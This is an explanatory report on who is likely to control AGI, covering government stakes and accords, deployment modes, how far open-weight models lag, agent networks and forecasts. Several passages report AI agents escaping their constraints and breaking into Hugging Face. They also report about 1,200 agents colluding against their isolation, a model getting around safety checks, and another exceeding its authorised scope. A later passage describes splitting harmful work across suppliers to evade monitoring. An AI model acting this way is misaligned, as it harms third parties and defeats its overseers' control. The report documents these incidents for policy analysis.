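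Governments can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised, but it took no seat on the board. A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however small the stake. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of approving the company's sale to a Japanese buyer. An AI developer that has plenty of private money and doesn't need government approval has little reason to offer an ordinary stake or a golden share.

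### Washington at the end of 2026

American policy still relies heavily on the companies' cooperation. In August 2026, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to discuss how to regulate frontier models. The government kept its rules private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI in general.) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control:

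- Technical and operational controls that monitor what models can do, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports of both.

The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not set up a common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient one. The board committee may also be weaker than it sounds. At Meta, for example, the executive who signed the Accord has enough votes to elect the whole board.

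Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is a task force for coordinating federal policy, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not work as a research laboratory. Its other leading members are the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

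The Force will also consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. Its founding memorandum favours laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Neither body's instructions point towards a government takeover. But Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and his stated priority of being first could still lead to a takeover if officials came to believe that private companies were losing to China.

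### China and its developers

China is closer to the model of private companies under tight state direction. DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. But since 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. Chinese law also requires organisations to help with state intelligence work.

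The state can also get a seat on a company's board with a very small stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

China does not have a single national AGI project. Its developers compete with one another, and several publish their model weights, which a government seeking exclusive control would presumably forbid. But if Beijing decided to merge the developers, it would face weaker resistance from courts and shareholders than Washington would. The number of Chinese developers today is therefore not strong evidence of how many there would be in a crisis.

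### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the US version uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses AI.

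US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

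That would go beyond a 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese version, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is less specific. In it, Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military operations.

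The dialogue and the military understanding give neither country a say over the other's developers. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

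### Is a single project inevitable?

Some people expect governments to take over eventually, whatever they say now. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no state would leave such a powerful technology to a start-up. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that centralisation is plausible but not inevitable. Its appendix answers three arguments for inevitability, based on cost, decisive advantage and national security.

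Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but Forethought sees no reason why only one should remain. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can share the revenue and both make a profit. Competition may also speed up innovation, and antitrust law discourages monopolies.

This calculation assumes that competition leaves total revenue unchanged. Suppose that training costs each developer $100 billion and a monopolist would earn $250 billion. Two developers that shared this revenue equally would earn $125 billion each and cover their costs. If competition lowered prices and cut total revenue by a third, each would earn about $83 billion and lose money. A monopolist's revenue would then have to be more than three times the training cost for two developers to cover their costs.

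A leading developer might also gain a decisive strategic advantage by automating its research. Forethought takes this risk seriously but thinks governments could prevent it, either through outside oversight or by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and a developer's computing power grows 3.3-fold, a tenfold gap is about a year of progress. The rule would still limit the leader if automation compressed that year of progress into a month, because the gap is set in effective computing rather than time.

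Somebody would have to enforce these rules against the most capable company in the world. A government that could do so would already be closely directing the company, and the Accord contains no comparable duties. The reply shows that a single dominant project is avoidable, but it gives little indication of how likely governments are to avoid it.

On national security, Forethought agrees that the US government will very likely want to be heavily involved, but expects that contracts and partnerships could serve that purpose without a merger. Events in 2026 fit this view, since the government blocked a release, blacklisted a supplier and obtained voluntary promises without owning any of the developers.

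The Pentagon was able to remove Claude because other companies also build capable models. If only one company had an adequate system and refused the military's terms, the government would have a much stronger reason to take it over. A long lead for one developer therefore makes nationalisation more likely, especially if officials also believe that China is close behind.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner allows that his government project might consist of defence contracts or a joint venture, which Forethought counts as alternatives to centralisation. So far, the evidence for growing state control is much stronger than the evidence for a single project.

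### International projects and their rivals

Proposals for a shared international project borrow from older institutions such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in the 1950s. Members contribute according to national income and have one vote each. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. A similar laboratory for AI would let countries that cannot afford to develop frontier AI alone do so together. But if AGI has great military value, members will want to keep the results from outsiders, and perhaps from each other.

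Intelsat was created in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members invested and voted in proportion to their expected use of the system, which at first gave the American member more than half the votes. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar have suggested Intelsat as a model for AGI. The United States might accept such an arrangement because it could share the costs and benefits with allies while keeping the most influence.

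Intelsat did not need its main rival, the Soviet Union, to join, because it could operate alongside Intersputnik, the competing network the Soviets set up in 1971. With AGI, a rival project outside the consortium might cause the race that the consortium was meant to prevent. Forethought warns that merging Western projects could lead China to centralise its own development and try harder to steal the results. A consortium of American allies could have the same effect.

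In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a more ambitious plan, a Multinational AGI Consortium with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other such projects. The plan would work only if rivals joined and could detect cheating. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a secret project would need less computing each year to match a given forbidden model, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

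Disagreement over the order of steps is a further obstacle to international control. In 1946 the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and to give up its own bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. An AGI leader and its rivals would face the same dispute over whether the leader should hand over its best models before or after inspections begin. For now, governments find it easier to cooperate on supplies. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, a joint statement on AI supply chains, is about economic security, energy and minerals.

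### When no human body has control

A company or government has effective control of an AI system if it can see what the system is doing, decide to stop or change it, and get that decision carried out. It can lose these abilities while keeping all its legal rights, for example if the system copies itself to computers that its developer cannot reach. Smaller failures of containment have already happened. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints, beginning with a breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had lost control of what the models were doing, though it still controlled the models themselves.

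People could also lose control gradually. A developer might let AI systems run its experiments, then its computer security, and then much of its management, because rivals that did so were moving faster. Each step might be easy to reverse at first, but eventually the staff might no longer understand the work well enough to take it back. Nationalising the company would not help if officials then relied on the same systems for advice.

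A rule that humans must take part in decisions gives limited protection against this. An officer who approves 1,000 machine recommendations in a 12-hour shift satisfies the rule, but has about 43 seconds for each and little chance to notice a bad one.

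## Will AGI be kept inside laboratories, sold as a service or released to everyone?

Whoever controls a developer decides who may use its systems. The developer can keep a system for its own staff (internal deployment), open it to users it has vetted (restricted access), sell it to anyone who pays (a general service), or publish the weights. The choice affects whether outsiders can monitor the system, stop it, or know how capable it is.

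| Mode | Who can see what the system does | Who can withdraw it | What an outsider can learn about its capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer | The developer | Only what the developer, its invited testers or a leaker reveals |
| Restricted access | The developer, and each user for its own work | The developer, for one user or all | Published test results and the accounts of vetted users |
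| General service | The developer, and each user for its own work | The developer, for one user or all | Anyone can test the version on sale, but safeguards may hide some abilities |
| Open weights | Whoever runs each copy | Nobody | Anyone can test it, with or without safeguards |

How much a developer sees of its customers' activity depends partly on its contracts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company stores records of what customers do with its Mythos models, its strongest for hacking and biology, for 30 days to check for misuse. But some customers in its programme for security teams have contracts under which it stores nothing, and for now they can keep those terms when using the newest Mythos model. If one of them misused the model, Anthropic would have no record to examine afterwards.

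A developer can withdraw a service worldwide in an evening, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but it cannot recall published weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss of control as permanent, because anyone can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private machines. The same qualities attract users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it without fearing that the developer will change it or shut it down.

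Outsiders can misjudge a model even when they can buy access to it. OpenAI's published hacking scores for its GPT-6 Astra model come from an access level called Daybreak Blue, so an ordinary customer could not reproduce them. Outsiders know even less about how companies use their models internally. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's work caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored cases, and the public knows this only because the company chose to publish it.

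Internal deployment does not keep a system's effects inside the laboratory either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test that OpenAI was running, so a ban on selling the model would not have prevented the attack.

### One model at several levels of access

Developers increasingly deploy the same model in more than one way. In September 2026 Anthropic released a new model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

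Companies that Anthropic has not vetted can also use the restricted model indirectly, through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. It is available to every customer with a Claude Enterprise contract. The product ran on Mythos 5.1 at first and has run on its successor, Mythos 5.2, since November. Customers cannot use it to give the model other tasks.

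OpenAI restricted Astra more sharply. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model, then still in development, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met that threshold, the first of its models to do so. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In one test it took over a computer that had only opened a web page in a hardened browser.

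OpenAI released Astra to the public that month with safeguards against such use. It gave a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities and planned to extend that access to other defenders through Daybreak Blue. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. Vetting customers helps guard against misuse, but it does much less when the model may exceed its instructions whoever is using it.

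Restrictions can also loosen quickly. In April 2026, AISI recorded a large jump in hacking ability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests to an older, less capable model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic claims that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, Anthropic has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, and users have regained abilities without any change in policy.

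### What moves developers from one mode to another

Developers need revenue to pay for training, which pushes them towards selling their models. They can also earn money while restricting access. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. But chips serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time, so a developer whose best model speeds up its own research has another reason to keep that model internal.

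Misuse, by contrast, is easier to manage when the developer controls access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests that used tricks to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. A company running a service can notice the failed attempts and restrict or close the account, but nobody can do this for a downloaded model. When DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

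The threat of distillation is another reason to restrict access. Fable 5 passes requests that look like distillation attempts to a weaker model, as it does with requests about risky biology.

Competition discourages a leading developer from publishing its best model, because it would give away what it could have sold. A follower may gain users and influence by publishing a model that would sell poorly. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it began selling GPT-5. In Epoch's table, the open model scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Meta, which built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models, offers its much stronger Muse Spark only as a service. Today's open developers may also offer their best models only as a service if they take the lead.

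For now, open models put pressure on prices. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking tasks that both could always solve. At list prices, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM $6.12. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the newest open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A closed developer can respond by cutting prices or by releasing a better model sooner than it would have liked.

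Governments can push developers to restrict access. Export controls kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. The US government approved Mythos for a set of American organisations four days before it lifted the controls altogether, in effect choosing the first users. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

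Such pressure achieves less if other developers offer the same abilities. The export controls followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese open-weight family, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the controls kept customers from using Fable 5 for more than two weeks while the ability that worried officials remained available in other models.

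These pressures make developers more likely to release a model in stages than to choose one mode permanently. A developer first uses a new model internally, then gives it to selected users, then sells a version with safeguards. Some months later, another developer publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. All four modes then exist at once, and the fewest people have access to the most capable systems. If AGI arrives this way, much depends on how long each stage lasts.

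### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, it puts the lag at four months, or about eight points on its capabilities index.

To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the latest date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts the open model as level with a past leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. It then averages the lag over all the days in the period.

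This rule is generous. If Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag in 2026 would be six months. The choice of rule therefore matters more than the reported change from three months to four.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On the central scores, Kimi was at least five months behind at release. But its error range runs from 148 to 159, so it might have matched Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model.

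Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Closed developers also do not always release their best models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that is four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind what the company's staff can use.

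The gap between open and closed models also varies widely around its average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in about four months. Epoch's earlier average covers 34 months and its later one only five, so a single early or late release affects the later average much more.

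AISI measured hacking ability directly, and in July 2026 it published results for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It estimated that open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The newer estimate is based on 70 separate tasks of varying difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier.

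The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the leaders in hacking even when new. The four-to-seven-month range therefore fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two Chinese models, better than it fits V4 Pro.

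AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't plan far ahead. The networks also had no human defenders. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Later tests point to a wider gap. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 the best open model. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading US models at developing attacks. Z.ai and Moonshot may have fallen further behind, or the tests may measure different skills.

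All these figures describe past gaps. They measure how old a closed model was when an open one matched it, and AISI's comparisons stop at models from February 2026, before the jump in April. If the same range of four to seven months applied to Astra, an open model would match its full hacking abilities between January and April 2027. It could take longer if Astra's progress came from computing power that Chinese developers lack, or less time if they can copy the methods.

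An open model can do harm even if it is less capable than the leading model. When developers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, the fix becomes public before users receive the update. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Planners therefore need to know what open models can already do, as well as how far behind they are.

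Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in the article that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right, but about different targets, since a technology company with its own security team can adopt a new model much faster than a hospital can replace old equipment.

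### AGI as a network of agents

The four modes are based on the assumption that AGI is a single model that somebody decides to deploy. The engineer Eric Drexler questioned this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program. Some services would build other services. Once the collection could supply a new service for any task people wanted done, it would be as general as an AGI, even if no single system in it was.

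Drexler thought people could control such a collection of services more easily than one powerful agent. Each service would have a limited job, budget and time to finish, and people could use some services to check the work of others. No service would need long-term goals of its own.

Critics answered that customers would want agents that handle long jobs without supervision, and that one system trained on a whole job may do it better than a chain of specialists. Later developments partly support them. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 beats the listed OpenAI and Google models at coding, scientific research and reading charts, and also does well at controlling simulated robots. A single model that does all of this fits poorly with Drexler's picture of many narrow systems.

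Fable 5.2 combines a main model, classifiers that monitor it, and two older models that take over blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Companies that use it add their own tools and instructions, and often run many copies with different jobs.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise the possibility of a "patchwork AGI", in which general ability first appears in a group of agents that are each less than general. The agents have different skills, tools and access to data, and they pass work to one another. This arrangement saves money because cheap specialists can do routine work that doesn't need an expensive model. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety research has concentrated on individual systems and also needs to cover the transactions between them.

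A group can become more capable without any improvement in its members. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. It will complete the job correctly about 36% of the time. If a second agent catches four out of five errors and sends each of those steps back once, the success rate rises to about 79%, assuming that errors are independent and the checker never rejects correct work. Testing either agent alone would not reveal this improvement.

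Agents can also form a group that nobody planned. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the Hugging Face attack. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Only one developer's agents were involved, and the incident became so large because they cooperated, which a count of developers or models would not show.

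Drexler's services and the patchwork may be temporary. Passing work between agents takes time and loses information, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If one model becomes better and cheaper than every specialist, the network will consist mostly of copies of that model, and its developer will matter a great deal. The network could last if specialists remain cheaper, or if different companies hold data and permissions they will not share.

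Planners should look at different parts of a system depending on which risk concerns them. Suppose 500 companies run 10,000 agents built on three models. A planner worried about hidden flaws should look at the three models, because one flaw could affect thousands of agents at once. If the concern is concentrated power, the planner should ask who runs the marketplace where agents find and pay each other, since that company could exclude any of the 500 without building a model itself. Finding out whether the network has reached AGI would require testing the agents together.

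Networks also weaken the control that a paid service normally gives its developer. Each supplier sees only the requests sent to its own model, so an attacker could split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and send them to different companies. Legal thresholds aimed at large developers might not cover a network of small ones. If one supplier withdraws its model, the agents that used it can switch to another, which makes a network of paid services almost as hard to recall as open weights.

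## How much can forecasts tell us about the structure?

Far more people have forecast when AGI will arrive than who will have it. By the second half of 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores predictions for accuracy, had estimated the date of the first general AI system. Their combined estimate was November 2030. Only 98 had predicted who would develop AGI first, and 97 had estimated the chance that a government project would do so.

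The AGI questions that Metaculus listed at that time included eleven about the world five years after AGI, on subjects such as poverty, employment and human extinction, and three about who would build it. None was about the gap between the United States and China or about open weights, though the site may cover these elsewhere. Metaculus has already settled some questions about timing, including *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, which resolved as no.

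Expert surveys also concentrate on dates and effects. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a standing expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel expected AI to have large effects on society by 2040, and its median member compared AI to a "technology of the century". AI could have such effects whether one company owned it or anyone could download it. The review itself leaves out the relative capabilities of different countries.

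### Which developer will be first?

Forecasters on Metaculus gave an 87% chance that a for-profit corporation would develop the first AGI, but they did not agree on which one. In 2025, the 61 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Google's parent company Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By June 2026, with 78 forecasters, Anthropic had risen to second at 26.4%. Alphabet still led at 33.1%, although Google DeepMind was then third on Epoch's index. Forecasters may have thought that Google's money and chips would matter more than its current models.

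Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have disagreed with this order. In November 2025, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* had 60 traders, with OpenAI and Microsoft together at 29%, Google at 24%, Anthropic at 12%, and a government or group of governments at 9%. Google DeepMind was the favourite in two other Manifold markets, according to The Information.

Small differences in wording could explain some of this. A company that kept AGI for its own staff could be the first to develop it but not the first to reveal it. The Manifold market also ends in 2029, and if nobody has reached AGI by then, the company that has made the most progress wins. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 would therefore be betting on which company will be ahead in 2029.

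None of these figures gives any company more than 35%, so a plan written for one particular company would probably be for the wrong one.

We can learn even less from the forecasts about how far apart developers will be. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, traders on Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* gave a Chinese company a 3% chance of leading. The market would resolve the same way whether the top Chinese company was two weeks behind or two years behind. The market's creator also planned to settle it by "subjective judgement" of the models he could use.

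Metaculus asked how many new AI labs would become leading labs within two years of their founding, before 2030, which is close to asking how open the field will be. In June 2026, 41 forecasters gave about a 50% chance to none or one, 33% to two or three, and 12% to four or five. The question covers only companies entering the field, and the number of leading labs could still fall if others merged or dropped out.

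A short-term contest shows how a newcomer can upset such forecasts. In Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* competition, the crowd gave six well-known developers a combined 73%, with OpenAI highest at 29%. An organisation outside the six won. The crowd had given that outcome 28%, but forecasters had no way to name the winner. The 28% was a respectable forecast, though a single result can't show whether the crowd is good at such questions.

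### Will a government be in control?

The most thorough forecast on this question appears to be *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), which reports a three-hour workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). At the workshop, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system able to make research on AI algorithms ten times faster. The estimates apply only if someone in the United States develops the first such system by 2035.

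For a project to count as government-led, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and it had to acquire the finished model. The average estimate was 34%, with a 90% range of 11% to 61%. The professional forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

Participants thought nationalisation unlikely. They gave 14 of the 34 percentage points to a government-led consortium of laboratories, nine to a single private contractor, four each to a government laboratory and the nationalisation of a company, and three to legal compulsion of a company. So about two-thirds of the total went to arrangements that Forethought, in its reply to Aschenbrenner, treats as alternatives to centralisation.

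Before estimating, participants looked at 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 23% of the past AI developments. A forecaster's starting point therefore depends heavily on which of these categories AGI most resembles. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* used a similar method and found that the government controlled 35% of innovations in wartime or the Cold War and 19% in peacetime. Its illustrative estimate of the chance that the government will control the first AGI was 30% to 31%. One reader objected that the idea of government control was applied poorly in the data.

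Several public forecasting questions cover related events. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers a government takeover of at least one company or project before 2029. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* defines control as direct managerial authority. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* resolves yes only if the government meets a list of conditions, such as moving the core research team to a secure location.

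| Event | Forecast by | Date | People | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government project develops the first AGI | Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | 97 | 11% |
| The US government takes control of an American AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 82 | 20% |
| The US government takes control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | Manifold | April 2025 | 84 | 30% |
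| The US runs a "Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029 | Manifold | January 2025 | 42 | 35% |
| A US-led project builds and acquires the first system that speeds up AI research tenfold, if it appears in the US by 2035 | IAPS workshop | 2025 | 11 | 34% |

These figures are hard to reconcile. Traders gave a full Manhattan Project a higher probability than Metaculus forecasters later gave the loss of control of a single company. In January 2025, the related markets listed beside Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* put the chance that the United States would nationalise a top laboratory by 2030 at 42%. They put the chance that the United States or Britain would nationalise any frontier laboratory by 2035 at 44%, only two percentage points higher despite the additional country and five more years.

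Metaculus has a similar problem. In October 2024, the 90 people who had answered its question *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) gave a 10% chance that a government project would develop the first AGI. Two months later, Metaculus showed a 12% chance that a nationalised organisation would develop it, although a nationalised developer would normally be part of a government project.

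The 10% estimate had risen only to 11% by the second half of 2026, even though the US government had by then blocked a model's release and blacklisted its developer. Only seven more people had answered, so the estimate may have barely changed because few people had revisited the question. Some questions attract almost nobody. For example, Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* had two forecasters in October 2025.

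A government could also start an AGI project without being the first to finish. The estimate for *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) was November 2027 in October 2025, and February 2028 within a year after that. That is more than two and a half years before Metaculus' date for the first general AI system. Together with the 11%, this suggests that forecasters expect a government to start a project but a company to finish first, though different people answered the questions.

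### How reliable are AGI forecasts?

Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft most of their review. They supplied outlines and checked the results, and they report that early drafts included wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. Each co-author then checked every reference. The review contains no new data, so its conclusions are as strong as the studies it cites.

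One weakness of AGI forecasting is that nobody has a track record, because AGI has not arrived. An analysis of 95 older predictions about AI could not distinguish experts' forecasts from non-experts', or from earlier predictions that had failed.

Few independent models exist either. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020, which estimates when developers will have enough computing power to match a benchmark based on the human brain. Modest changes to its biological assumptions can move the date by decades. Tom Davidson's later model adds the effect of AI on AI research. Small teams or single authors built these models, and no one has systematically replicated them. Two such models may agree only because they share an assumption.

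Skill at short-term questions might not carry over to AGI. Superforecasters have excellent records in forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics, but their skill did not fully carry over even to AI questions that were settled within a year or so. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests, and the superforecasters missed by more. In the second year the AI experts did better, but the superforecasters still predicted too little progress.

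Discussion does not reliably lead people to agree. In a separate tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of debate. Similarly, in the IAPS workshop's forecasts about structure, participants' initial estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones.

Forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. If such similar descriptions can produce forecasts 69 years apart, differences in how questions define "government project" or "leading lab" could easily explain much of the disagreement about structure.

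Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have consistently moved earlier. Metaculus' estimate was around 2070 in 2020 and around 2033 in early 2026. Estimates from surveys and computing models have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues think this shared movement is fairly strong evidence, though they put little trust in any particular year. Forecasts of who will control AGI show no such shared movement.

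### Why structure is harder to forecast than timing

Trends that combine many people's decisions can help forecast timing. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used to train frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Many companies, chip designers and investors contributed to that growth, and it continued even when individual projects failed.

A few people can change the structure of the field almost overnight. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic and the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman were both decisions of this kind. Someone who understood the technology perfectly could still have failed to predict either event.

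It can also be hard to say afterwards whether a government took control, because the answer depends on the definition. The Commerce Department decided who could use Anthropic's models but did not run the company. Under the IAPS definition, it did not take control, since it neither directed the training nor acquired a model.

That definition excludes some arrangements that many people would call government control. If the White House received daily reports on a training run and could stop it, but never did, and the company then deployed the model, IAPS would count this as private development. The same would be true if a law only required the company to hand over a copy of the finished model. A combination of the two arrangements could count as a government-led project.

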